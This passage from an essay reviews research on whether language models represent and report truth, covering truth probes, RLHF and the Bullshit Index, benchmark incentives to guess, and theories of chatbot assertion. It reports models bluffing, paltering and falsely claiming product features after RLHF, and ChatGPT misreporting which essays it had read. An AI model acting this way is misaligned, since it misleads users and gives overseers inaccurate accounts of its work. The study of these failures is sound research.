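These failures don't show that a model can solve such problems without representing the solution. Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the models could answer the counting and arithmetic questions, and a model that can't work out a sum has no correct result to represent. Their models were also small, with at most 9 billion parameters. A current assistant would usually write out the steps of a long calculation, and a probe that reads one vector at the end of an unsolved equation would miss those steps.

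Vicidomini's results also suggest that a clear truth signal depends on the model having learned the fact. He compared pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". A single direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.938 on 45 pairs of common facts and 0.792 on 250 pairs from a harder collection. The model correctly completed only 32 percent of 200 sentences from the harder collection. A full linear probe scored higher on both sets, at 0.989 and 0.854, so the single direction didn't capture all the information.

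A probe with only two classes must label every statement true or false, even one about a person who never appeared in the training text. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) argue that existing methods rest on flawed assumptions and propose a probe with more than two classes.

### Whether the hidden states add anything to the output

In most of these experiments, the researchers wrote the statements. When a model writes a wrong answer itself, its internal states might still indicate the error. If so, a probe could catch errors that a reader couldn't.

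*Revealing economic facts* (2025) supports this idea. A linear model trained on hidden states (the recorded vectors), with only a few dozen labelled examples, often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model's written answers, especially for less common statistics. This held for language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Part of the advantage could come from the labelled examples, which the language model didn't have. But after training on other statistics, the method could also be more accurate than the written answers on a statistic it had no labelled examples for.

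Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, reached a similar conclusion. From fifty questions they computed the average difference between the vectors for right and wrong answers, then used this direction to choose answers in multiple-choice tests. Qwen-2.5-1.5B's score on school science questions rose from 41.0 to 61.1 percent. But the lower figure came from comparing the probabilities the model gave to the wording of each option, which can favour a familiar phrase over a correct one.

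A fairer comparison would let the model choose a letter, as a student would. If it scored much higher that way, the gap would come partly from how the researchers had read its answers. The direction's advantage also disappeared when a model wrote its own answers to trivia questions. Armstrong and colleagues had it write five answers to each question and used the direction to choose one. This got 35.3 percent right, compared with 36.0 percent when the model picked the most probable token at each step. A perfect choice among the five would have got 46.7 percent. They attribute the result to the change in format, because they had computed the direction from short exam answers and the model's own answers were longer.

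Two studies from late 2026 found that hidden states add little to what researchers can learn from prompts and outputs. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states predicted whether an answer would be correct at most about 3 percentage points better than features of the prompt did, and in one group of questions they did worse. A question's category already explained most of the difference in correctness, since the models got 62 percent right in one category and under 20 percent in another. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding hidden states to information from the output raised AUROC by only 0.0016 to 0.0596. On one of the two tasks, the output information already worked so well that there was little room for improvement.

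Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to rule out superficial clues. If correct answers tend to be short, for example, a probe could succeed by measuring length. They added the word "True" or "False" after each of the model's answers and trained the probe to detect whether that word was correct. Right and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so neither the answer's length nor the added word was useful by itself. Probes trained on one set of trivia questions scored between 0.69 and 0.76 on new questions from that set, and between 0.57 and 0.74 on two other sets.

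This is some of the better evidence that models carry a general signal about their own answers, but the design doesn't exclude every shortcut. If short answers are more often right, "True" is more often appropriate after a short answer, so a probe can beat chance by combining answer length with the added word. Bhandari and colleagues' best probes were small neural networks, which can learn such combinations. Success on the other two sets makes a shortcut less likely, unless the same clue works there too. Even without a shortcut, a score of 0.7 means the probe ranks a wrong answer above a right one about three times in ten.

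### Truth and common opinion

Herrmann and Levinstein point out that researchers have to train probes on settled facts, since they need to know the right labels. But most of those facts are also easy to look up and widely believed, so a probe trained on them could be detecting what people commonly say.

Separating truth from common opinion requires testing claims that many people get wrong. Armstrong and colleagues' results provide a rough test. A direction computed from science questions raised scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, by only 4.8 to 12.9 percentage points, while a direction computed from TruthfulQA itself raised them by at least 38. In most of their models, the two directions were nearly at right angles. If the science direction detected truth in general, it should have helped more with misconceptions. The TruthfulQA direction isn't clearly a truth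 direction either. Right answers in that test are often more cautious than wrong ones, so the direction may reflect caution rather than truth.

A cleaner experiment would extend Ravfogel and colleagues' artificial world by training a network on texts that mostly name the wrong capital for one country but also include details that fit the right one, such as where parliament meets and where foreign ambassadors live. Researchers could then test the common claim with a truth direction learned from claims about other countries. The network would be doing more than counting claims if this direction marked the common claim as false. If the direction marked it as true, critics could fairly say that the direction tracks opinion.

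### Four standards for belief

Even if a probe detected truth rather than popularity, the model might not use that information. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four standards, each a matter of degree, that an internal state should meet to count as a belief.

*Accuracy* means that the state is mostly right about things the model should have learned. Current models meet this standard for simple, well-known facts. Vicidomini's score of 0.938 and Ying and colleagues' scores above 0.95 are strong evidence of this, and they are enough to reject the claim that no internal state differs between true and false statements.

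*Coherence* means that the states fit together logically, and that rewording a claim doesn't change the verdict. Models now meet part of this standard, since probes in the right layers can handle "not" and "and". But Poulis and colleagues found that a short question before the statement could change the direction, and Bhandari and colleagues cite work in which paraphrases and typos caused probes to make errors. Researchers could test the rest by wording each claim in many ways and checking that the probe's ratings behave like probabilities. For instance, the probe should never rate "Paris is in France and Proust was French" as more likely than "Paris is in France". The test can be run without knowing which claims are true, so it could include open questions.

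*Uniformity* means that the same way of reading the state works across subjects. The evidence is mixed. One probe can cover definitions, science and fiction, but not counting or longer sums. Ying and colleagues' general direction is promising, and the obvious next step is to train such a probe on many subjects and test it on one left out of the training. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as partly practical. A model could track truth differently for every subject, but researchers would then have no single state to identify.

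*Use* means that the model relies on the state when it produces text, as people rely on their beliefs. This standard matters most for the charge of indifference, and it has the least support. Ravfogel and colleagues changed a model's answers by pushing its states along a truth direction, but only for sentences about which languages people speak. Ying and colleagues tested a smaller Llama model more broadly, on 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one subject raised the odds of the right answer against a wrong one by about 5 percent on average, while the general direction lowered them by about 7 percent. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a blend that a probe can detect but the model doesn't use. The general direction also included information about sycophancy, which may have interfered on purely factual questions.

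Herrmann and Levinstein describe a better test of whether a model uses its internal representation of truth. Suppose a user is about to go out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model should recommend the umbrella. Researchers could then alter its internal state so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, and ask again. If that state works as a belief, the model should now recommend the newspaper, which would still give some protection. If it recommended the apple or produced nonsense, the change would only have damaged the model.

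To be convincing, the experiment would need several tasks that depend on the same fact, such as packing for a trip or explaining why a character in a story got wet. The answers to all of them should change to fit the altered belief, while answers about unrelated facts stay the same. Pushing the states equally far in a random direction should not produce this pattern. Researchers have so far mostly tested true-or-false verdicts and single facts. A changed answer in those tests shows that a direction can influence the output, but not that the model reasons from it.

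## Whether training and checking tie output to truth

A model can represent a fact internally even if its training never rewarded it for stating facts. An assistant's output depends on which answers its developers rewarded, and on whether anything checks the text before a user relies on it. Critics who say that truth plays no part in producing the output often mean that training doesn't reward true answers, or that nothing checks them. Both criticisms are fairly accurate for a pretrained model used on its own, but for assistants their accuracy varies greatly with the kind of question.

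### Whether raters reward truth

DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, describes RLHF as a system in which "truth carries no gradient". Training uses the gradient to adjust the model's internal numbers toward higher reward, so DeVilling is claiming that an answer gets no extra reward for being true. DeVilling argues that raters choose answers that are helpful, thorough and polished, and mark down those that admit uncertainty, so the model learns to sound confident whether or not it has evidence. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) similarly holds that reward models learn raters' preference for confidence, so a plausible invention can score higher than an admission of ignorance.

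DeVilling's examples include two transcripts from late 2024. When a user asked for the time in Tokyo, a commercial model answered 3:47 PM, then apologised when the user pointed out that it had no access to the time. A coding assistant explained how to use FastJSON, a library the user had called hypothetical. Both models were bluffing, but the transcripts don't show that RLHF caused it. A pretrained model would probably also answer a question about the time with a time, because that usually comes next in text.

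The claim about gradients is also too strong. In the most common design, a well-fitted reward model sets the gap between the rewards for two answers according to how often raters prefer one to the other:

$$r_{\text{true}} - r_{\text{false}} = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Here q is the share of raters who choose the true answer. If 80 percent choose "Paris" over "Lyon", the gap is ln 4, or about 1.39, and training pushes the model towards "Paris". If the raters know nothing about the subject and both answers are equally well written, q is 50 percent and the gap is zero, which is the situation DeVilling describes. If the false answer sounds more confident and only 40 percent choose the true one, the gap is about −0.41, and training pushes the model towards the false answer. So training favours the truth where raters can recognise it, but may favour falsehoods where they can't.

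Developers can also ask raters to look for truth. For InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT, OpenAI told about forty contractors to favour answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. "Truthful" in practice meant whatever a contractor could recognise as true, and the contractors often disagreed with one another. Still, the approach worked on easy questions. The larger versions of GPT-3, which had only learned to predict text, completed "Two plus two equals" with "five" up to a quarter of the time, presumably because people often quote that line from George Orwell's *1984*. After training on human feedback, all but one of the versions stopped. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that RLHF and related methods have made models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

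### The Bullshit Index

To find out what RLHF does to truthfulness, researchers need to compare the same model before and after it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, did this with two small open models. They wanted to distinguish a model that is wrong because it has bad information from one that disregards the information it has, so they defined a measure called the Bullshit Index:

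$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma}\sqrt{k(1-k)}$$

For each statement, the researchers record the model's belief, which is the probability it assigns to the statement being true, and its claim, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. μ₁ is the average belief for statements the model claims are true, and μ₀ is the average for those it claims are false. σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and k is the share of statements the model claims are true. The result r is the correlation between beliefs and claims.

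Suppose a model's beliefs about four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. Their standard deviation is about 0.354. If the model claims that the first two are true and the last two false, the averages are 0.85 and 0.15, so r is 0.7 ÷ 0.354 × 0.5, or about 0.99. Other patterns of claims give different results:

| Claims about the four statements | r | BI | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | Claims follow beliefs |
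| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.14 | 0.86 | Claims mostly ignore beliefs |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | −0.99 | 0.01 | Claims reverse beliefs |

The last row shows a consistent liar, who scores low because lying requires a view about what is true. This matches Frankfurt's distinction between liars and bullshitters.

However, the index measures whether a model's claims rise and fall with its beliefs, which isn't quite the same as whether it believes what it claims. If the four beliefs were 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the model claimed that only the first two statements were true, its index would be only 0.11, even though it rated both as more likely false than true. The index is also undefined for a model that claims every statement is true, because there are no beliefs to average for μ₀.

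Measuring belief is difficult too. Liang and colleagues asked the model a separate multiple-choice question and used the probability it gave to the relevant answer as the measure of its belief. This is simpler than looking for a truth direction in the model's internal activity, but the multiple-choice answer is also output, and training can change it.

### The shop assistant experiment

In the main experiment, an AI shop assistant helps a customer choose among three products. The customer sees only the prices and asks for a particular feature. The assistant has private notes on the products. Liang and colleagues varied whether the notes on the cheapest product listed the feature, ruled it out, or didn't mention it. This gave 3,600 scenarios. Another language model then classified what the assistant claimed about the feature.

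RLHF had trained the assistant to satisfy customers immediately. The table gives the percentage of cases in which one of the models, Llama-3-8b, claimed that the product had the feature:

| What the notes indicated | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5 | 97.8 |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9 | 84.5 |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8 | 67.9 |

The older Llama-2-7b changed in much the same way. In one scenario, a customer wanted a television with an OLED screen, and the notes gave no screen type for two of the three sets. Before RLHF, the model pointed this out. After RLHF, it answered that the two sets "could potentially deliver superior picture quality with deeper blacks".

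By these figures, Llama-3-8b was roughly 76 percentage points more likely before RLHF to claim the feature when the product had it than when it didn't, and only 30 points more likely afterward. The Bullshit Index rose by about 0.29. Liang and colleagues found that the models' measured beliefs had not become confused to the same extent, and concluded that the models had mainly become less committed to reporting them.

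After RLHF, customers gave more than 80 percent of responses the top rating. But the assistant also *paltered* more, misleading people with statements that are literally true, and each instance lowered the quality of customers' purchases more than before. The counts of paltering and other rhetorical tricks are less reliable than the table above, because people who judged the same texts hardly agreed on which ones contained these tricks.

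The experiment shows that RLHF can make a model much less truthful, but not that it usually does. The two models had 7 and 8 billion parameters and dated from 2023 and 2024. More importantly, the customer couldn't see whether a television had an OLED screen, so a false "yes" satisfied them more than an honest "no". This is the case where fewer than half the raters prefer the true answer. An obvious remedy is to collect ratings after customers have used the product. In an earlier paper, Liang and others proposed simulating that kind of hindsight.

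*Machine Bullshit* also gives much higher indexes for two larger models, 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, but these are weak evidence. They come only from scenarios where the assistant's instructions mentioned a flaw in what it was selling. A perfectly honest assistant would admit the flaw every time, so its claims would never vary and couldn't correlate with anything. The paper's formula also doesn't yield these scores from the correlations printed beside them, −0.48 and −0.13.

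### Why marking schemes reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame many confident errors on the way developers mark tests. Suppose a model's best answer to a question has a 50 percent chance of being right. Under right-or-wrong marking, guessing earns 0.5 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so it pays to guess. If a wrong answer cost 3 points, guessing would earn 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 on average, and it would pay to decline. In general, if the chance of being right is p and an error costs L points, guessing pays only when

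$$p - (1-p)L > 0, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, guessing is better than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 75 percent. With no penalty, any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

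In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects a developer's choices. They gave four models 4,326 short factual questions and tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and declines if the two answers conflict. With GPT-5, the safeguard reduced wrong answers from about 44 percent to 14 percent, but it also reduced right answers from 49 to 42 percent. A company that adopted it would therefore score lower on a leaderboard that counts only right answers. If the leaderboard also deducted one point for each wrong answer, the safeguard would raise GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.28.

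Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust. But in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the models remained overconfident even when told the penalty. When the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to everything.

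This account of bluffing differs from DeVilling's. Right-or-wrong marking rewards truth, since only correct answers earn marks, and a student who guesses in an exam hopes to be right. The marking fails because it treats a false answer as no worse than no answer. If Kalai and colleagues are right, a bluffing model's answers may still be selected for truth, but they don't show the user how likely they are to be wrong. Their experiment changed only the instructions and the marking, without retraining any model under the new rules, so it is good evidence about incentives but doesn't show how many of today's errors the old marking caused.

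A model can decline to answer at the right times only if something in it indicates when it is unsure. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites Kadavath and colleagues' finding that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. When a calibrated model gives its answers a 70 percent chance of being right, about 70 percent of them are. DeVilling points out that calibration isn't enough. Suppose a model has 70 percent confidence in each of 50 answers and gets 35 right. If it words every one as "The answer is X", the user receives 15 false statements with nothing to distinguish them from the 35 true ones.

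*The System Hallucination Scale* also mentions a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. This is compatible with Kalai and colleagues' view that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can decline to answer. Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the correct answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know", so their proof shows that no model can answer everything correctly, but not that a model must state falsehoods.

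### Answers that a program can check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the truth of an answer clearly affects how the model is updated, because a program checks the answer and gives no reward for a wrong one, however persuasive the working looks.

Models trained in this way often write out their steps, which can prevent errors that consulting a database would not. When researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. Like other models, it processes tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, a later model trained to reason at length, spelled the word out letter by letter and reached the right answer, 1. But writing out reasoning doesn't always help. Liang and colleagues found that models instructed to sell something produced more empty rhetoric and more paltering when asked to reason first, because they reasoned toward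 the goal they had been given.

Models have improved fastest where answers can be checked. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scores 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, and has helped solve long-standing open problems. The 2023 tests of ChatGPT with Wolfram Alpha that Hicks, Humphries and Slater cited are now weak evidence of what models can do.

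Proof checkers provide the strictest test. A mathematician or a model writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program accepts each step only if it follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results by fixed rules. If a model invents a theorem to fill a gap, the checker rejects the proof. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A checker would not have accepted the proof of the theorem that Andrew Wiles announced in 1993, in which specialists found a serious gap that took about a year to repair.

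Once a proof passes the checker, the theorem is true whatever the model was aiming at, even if the model tried thousands of dead ends or produced each line only because it was probable. On Fisher's view, adding a check for truth is enough to stop a model from bullshitting, and a proof checker is a very good check. The Glasgow objection that a model consults its sources only to seem convincing has little force here, since how convincing a proof seems doesn't affect whether it passes.

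People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, because a model could prove a slightly different theorem. Tests for computer code are weaker than proofs, because they cover only the cases that someone thought to include. No one can derive a fact like France's capital from axioms, so a check has to compare the answer with some record of the world and can be no more reliable than that record.

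### Searching before answering

Letting a model search the web is the most common way to give it such a record. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives results for models from late 2025. GPT-5 scored 77.7 percent on questions it could use search to answer and 55.8 percent on questions it had to answer from memory. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 73.2 and 30.6 percent. But the two sets of questions were different, so the gaps don't measure the effect of search alone. A model may also score low because it often declines to answer, not because it often errs.

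HalluHard, a benchmark of 950 difficult opening questions with two follow-ups each, allows a better comparison because models can answer the same questions with and without search. It covers legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and programming. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60 percent of cases without search and about 30 percent with it. GPT-5.2 Thinking hallucinated in 38.2 percent of cases even with search.

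Search roughly halved one model's errors, but many remained. A search can return nothing useful, or a page that is wrong. The model can also cite a relevant page for a claim the page doesn't contain, which a user won't notice without opening the link. Kalai and colleagues add that search doesn't change the incentive to guess. If a search fails and the grading gives no credit for admitting it, the model still scores best by inventing an answer.

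### How often current models are wrong

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests recall of difficult facts in fields including law, health, business and software. Its net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly, with no penalty for declining to answer. Claude Fable 5.2, the current leader, answers 79 percent correctly and has a net score of 67, so it gets about 12 percent wrong. It declines or only partly answers the remaining 9 percent.

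This is a large improvement in a year. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above zero, so they were wrong nearly as often as they were right. By April 2026 the top score was 33. According to Artificial Analysis figures, GPT-5.5 had the most right answers at the time, 57 percent, but it also got about 37 percent of the questions wrong, for a net score of 20. In September the top score was 44 on the old question set. The set used since October leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the rise to 67 probably understates the progress.

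In the same results, the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, doesn't get 21 percent of questions right, and it gives a wrong answer to more than half of those. Gemini 4 Carbon gives a wrong answer to only 4 percent of the questions it doesn't get right, and it declines or partly answers the rest. But a low rate doesn't prove that a model can answer many questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a phone, has one of the next-lowest rates, at 8 percent. A user needs to know both this rate and the share of questions a model gets right, because a model that declined every question would give no wrong answers but would be useless.

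Models differ even more when the right response is always to decline. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented names of bacterial species and told them they could answer "NA" for a species they didn't know. GPT-5-nano made something up for 0.5 percent of the names and Llama-3.2-3B for 92 percent. All of these models predict tokens, so token prediction can't explain the difference. Size and later training must account for much of it.

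Models may also handle completely invented names better than obscure real ones. On HalluHard, they tended to decline questions about things that didn't exist. They had more trouble with things that appear only a few times in the training text, where they seemed to recognise the subject and then filled in the missing details. This is roughly what the argument about rarely mentioned birthdays predicts. Asking a chatbot about something made up is therefore not a very good test of its honesty.

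Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists this recall test among the nine in the company's main ranking of models. So at least one prominent ranking now penalises wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues recommended, which gives developers a commercial reason to reduce bluffing.

### Which questions assistants track the truth on

An assistant's output depends on the truth for some questions but not for others. If a theorem were false, the checker would not accept a proof of it. If France moved its capital this morning, an assistant with search would probably report the move as soon as news sites did. But if a little-known official had been born in May instead of March, a model without search might well guess the same birthday. In the shop experiment, when a product lacked the feature the customer wanted, the retrained assistant still claimed the product had it about two times in three.

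Truth-tracking is harder to judge in open-ended work without an answer key, such as a research report. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although two lead Epoch's index of general ability.

A report can fall short of a good analyst's work without saying anything false, for example by missing the main finding. A program can confirm that a quotation is accurate or a sum is right, but it can't easily tell whether the report left out something important. Developers therefore have to rely most on human or AI judges here, and those judges may reward a report for seeming thorough.

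Paltering exploits this gap. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, an assistant tells a customer, "Historically, the fund has demonstrated strong returns", but doesn't mention the high risks. A program that compared the sentence with the fund's records would find no error. To catch the omission, a checker would have to know what the customer was trying to decide and which facts would have changed her mind.

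## Whether a model can assert or testify

When a pharmacist tells a customer the safe dose of a medicine, the pharmacist vouches for it, and the customer knows whom to blame if it is wrong. Many philosophers think this is part of how testimony passes on knowledge. Freiman (2024) explains in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* that these philosophers hold speakers responsible for the truth of what they tell others. If a chatbot can't take on that responsibility, people need some other reason to believe its answers.

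Suppose Nadia asks a chatbot how many tablets of a medicine an adult can safely take in a day. It outputs "The maximum is eight." She points out that the leaflet gives a maximum of four. The chatbot outputs "You're right, and I apologise. The maximum is four." Philosophers disagree about whether the chatbot made a claim, withdrew it and apologised, as it appears to have done.

The philosopher Edward Craig distinguished informants from mere sources of information. People check whether a source such as a thermometer is accurate, but they don't argue with it or wonder if it is honest, as they might with an informant. In *The Inconsistency Critique*, Petruzella (2026) argues that most people treat chatbots as informants, since they challenge the answers and accept corrections, as Nadia did. But the argument is about whether people's habits are consistent, and treating a machine as an informant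 doesn't show that it can vouch for anything.

### The thesis of chatbot assertion

*Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne 2024) examines the *thesis of chatbot assertion*, that current chatbots can assert things and sometimes do. The paper gives three reasons to take the thesis seriously. Chatbots seem to be meant partly to inform people, because people would use them much less if the answers were rarely right. They also seem to produce different kinds of speech, since a false sentence is an error in medical advice but not in a short story. And they mostly behave as people who assert things should. The chatbot withdrew its maximum of eight when Nadia cited the leaflet, and it would have offered reasons for the figure if she had asked.

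Williams and Bayne then set out four objections:

- *Understanding:* a speaker must understand what she asserts, and a system trained on text may not understand words like "red" or "sad".
- *Attitudes:* asserting requires beliefs and intentions. Someone who says a sentence to test a microphone understands it but doesn't assert it.
- *Mentalizing:* on Paul Grice's influential account, a speaker intends her listener to believe something partly because he recognises that intention. She must therefore be able to think about his mind.
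- *Normativity:* assertion has rules, as chess does, and a speaker must be subject to them.

The first two depend largely on the disputes about reference and belief. The fourth raises the new question of what it would take for the rules of assertion to apply to a machine.

### Function and sanction

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for assertion. A system's outputs must have a *descriptive function*, which is to be true or informative, and those who deal with the system must be able to *sanction* it when it breaks the rules of assertion.

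A model that has only been pretrained fails the first requirement, because the function of its outputs is to be likely continuations of a text. If such a model produced "eight", the output could serve that function even if the figure were wrong. Butlin and Viebahn think that further training for correctness, or for keeping to reliable sources, may give outputs a descriptive function.

Two chatbots could therefore give Nadia the same figure even though only one of them meets the requirement. The shop assistant that Liang and colleagues trained may not meet it, because its training rewarded claims that customers liked, whether or not they were true.

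As Williams and Bayne explain, Butlin and Viebahn think sanctioning a speaker has three conditions:

1. Other people keep track of the speaker's credibility.
2. The speaker is sensitive to this.
3. Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Users can keep track of how often a chatbot is wrong, and training on human ratings changes a model in response to people's judgements. Butlin and Viebahn therefore accept that some chatbots may meet the first two conditions. To show why the third is needed, they imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting bad readings. After enough reports, it cleans and recalibrates itself. It meets the first two conditions, but it seems wrong to say that it asserts the temperature or that pressing the button punishes it. They think lost credibility would probably be bad for a chatbot only if it were conscious or cared about something, and they see little reason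 to think that current chatbots meet either requirement.

If Nadia stops using the chatbot, the company loses a customer, but it is hard to see how the model is worse off. The thermometer example is harder to interpret. The thermometer has no interests, but it also can't explain a reading, defend it or do anything else with words. Any of these limitations might be why it doesn't seem to assert anything. Williams and Bayne similarly reply that the more of these verbal abilities one adds to the thermometer, the less obvious it is that it asserts nothing.

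### Assertion by degrees

Williams and Bayne conclude that the ability to assert comes in degrees. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today seems to be reporting a visit. But she may understand the word only partly, think little about what her listener knows, and have no reputation to lose. Williams and Bayne call her a *proto-asserter*. They think chatbots are proto-asserters too, though with different strengths. A chatbot, for example, is much better than a toddler at defending a claim. Green and Michel doubt that it makes sense to say that someone has partly promised or partly asserted something.

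The graded view describes the mixture of abilities well and explains why people's intuitions conflict, but it is less helpful about responsibility. If a toddler says something dangerously wrong, an adult is usually there to correct her, and nobody relies on her for medical advice. Nadia can know that the chatbot "proto-asserted" the number eight and still not know whether she can complain to anyone.

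### Chatbots as make-believe

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless but have meaning within a game of make-believe. An early example of a chatbot is ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s and which could imitate a psychotherapist. His secretary had watched him build it, but she still asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. Weizenbaum thought the program had induced delusional thinking. Mallory finds it more plausible that she was like a theatregoer who cries when a character dies, and wanted privacy.

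Make-believe can also teach people about the real world. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot imagines Italy as a boot and learns where the town is. Similarly, a person who reports that "Siri says the film is on at 8pm" is speaking within a make-believe, because on Mallory's view Siri hasn't literally said anything. Her listeners can learn when the film starts without believing that Siri said so. Mallory compares this to using a pocket calculator. People "ask" it questions and read its "answers" as numbers, and they learn from it because its outputs reliably match the correct results.

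On this account, a fictional adviser told Nadia that the maximum was eight, and she exported the figure to real life. Whether that was reasonable depends on how reliable the software is about doses, which Mallory thinks we have to work out separately for each system. Nadia does not need to export the apology, and she would be deluded only if she really believed that someone was sorry.

Williams and Bayne object that, on Mallory's account, chatbots differ from calculators only in how convincing the make-believe is, when chatbots seem substantively closer to human speakers. Mallory's case also assumes that people who talk about chatbots as speakers are either engaged in make-believe or under a mass delusion, but they could also be speaking loosely. Stone and Stojnić point out that people say a medical test "found" something without pretending that the test has a mind. Nadia could say that the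 chatbot "told" her the dose in the same sense.

Stone and Stojnić also show how someone can deny that a chatbot asserts anything and still accept that its words have meaning. They think that if a doctor accidentally sends a nurse a text meant for his child, such as "Don't forget the test at 4pm", the words still have a meaning, although he never meant to tell her anything. On this view, a chatbot's sentence "The maximum is eight" can be literally false even if the chatbot didn't assert it.

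### Following norms and being responsible under them

In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton describes chatbots as *norm-sensitive* but not *norm-responsible*. A norm-sensitive system adjusts its output to fit rules such as "correct your mistakes". A norm-responsible speaker recognises that the rules bind her, treats her claims as her own commitments, and answers for them.

Nadia's correction shows the difference. Her message about the leaflet became part of the text that the model was continuing. Training had rewarded apologies and corrections after messages like hers, so an apology with the right figure became the likely continuation. But if she starts a new conversation, the chatbot may output "eight" again. A pharmacist who apologised to one customer and then gave the next one the same wrong dose would have taken little responsibility for the mistake.

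Some chatbots now keep notes between conversations, and many write out their reasoning, but Leighton argues that storing an earlier statement isn't the same as being committed to it. For Leighton, commitment requires the system to treat the statement as its own, let it limit later outputs, and take responsibility for resolving any conflict. Researchers could test part of this by showing a system two of its past answers that give incompatible doses of a drug and seeing whether it points out the conflict without being asked. But Leighton also requires self-awareness, which this test couldn't establish.

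Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested how well twelve models understand what assertion requires, using examples of Moore's paradox such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Such a sentence could be true, but it is odd to assert because asserting that it is raining presents the speaker as believing it. Like people, the models mostly judged these sentences to make less sense than ordinary ones and more sense than contradictions.

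The researchers then had a pupil called Robin read the first half of the sentence aloud from a worksheet and add the second half as her own comment. This removed the oddness, because reading a sentence aloud doesn't require believing it. The models' acceptance of the sentences rose by 40 percentage points on average, or by 53 when they reasoned first. Their acceptance of ordinary sentences rose by only 15 points, or by 6 when they reasoned first. So most of the models distinguished asserting a sentence from reading it aloud.

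However, Zheng and colleagues found that this didn't come from reasoning about the speaker. They asked each model what it could say in various situations and, separately, what situations a speaker might be in if she said a given sentence. The two sets of answers didn't match. In their written reasoning, models often recalled the paradox and applied a rule about it. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers. This fits Leighton's description of norm-sensitivity, although the test was about invented speakers and didn't measure whether models stand by their own claims.

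The apology seems to report something about the chatbot itself. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced chatbots' denials that they are conscious to the example dialogues used in later training, since the wording was almost absent from the earlier training text. Šekrst argues that a model's statement about itself can count as evidence only if it refers to the state it describes and that state caused it. By this standard, "I apologise" is poor evidence that the chatbot regrets anything, because training on apologies would produce the same words even if it felt no regret. Nadia can, however, check the new figure against the leaflet.

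An apology can contain new errors. When Amanda Guinzburg confronted ChatGPT about its invented quotations, it promised her "a full, honest response". It then wrote that it couldn't open some of her essays, which implied that it had read the others, but Stone and Stojnić report that it hadn't read those either.

Leighton holds developers responsible for how they trained the model, deployers for where and how they offer it, and users for whether they check its output. This division can leave a gap in accountability. After Nadia's error, the developer could point to its warnings, the clinic that offered the chatbot could point to the developer, and both could ask why she didn't read the leaflet first. A pharmacist, by contrast, both gives the advice and answers for it. Leighton therefore recommends that people in high-stakes settings treat a chatbot's outputs as suggestions to verify, not as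 advice from a responsible adviser.

### Testimony without a human speaker

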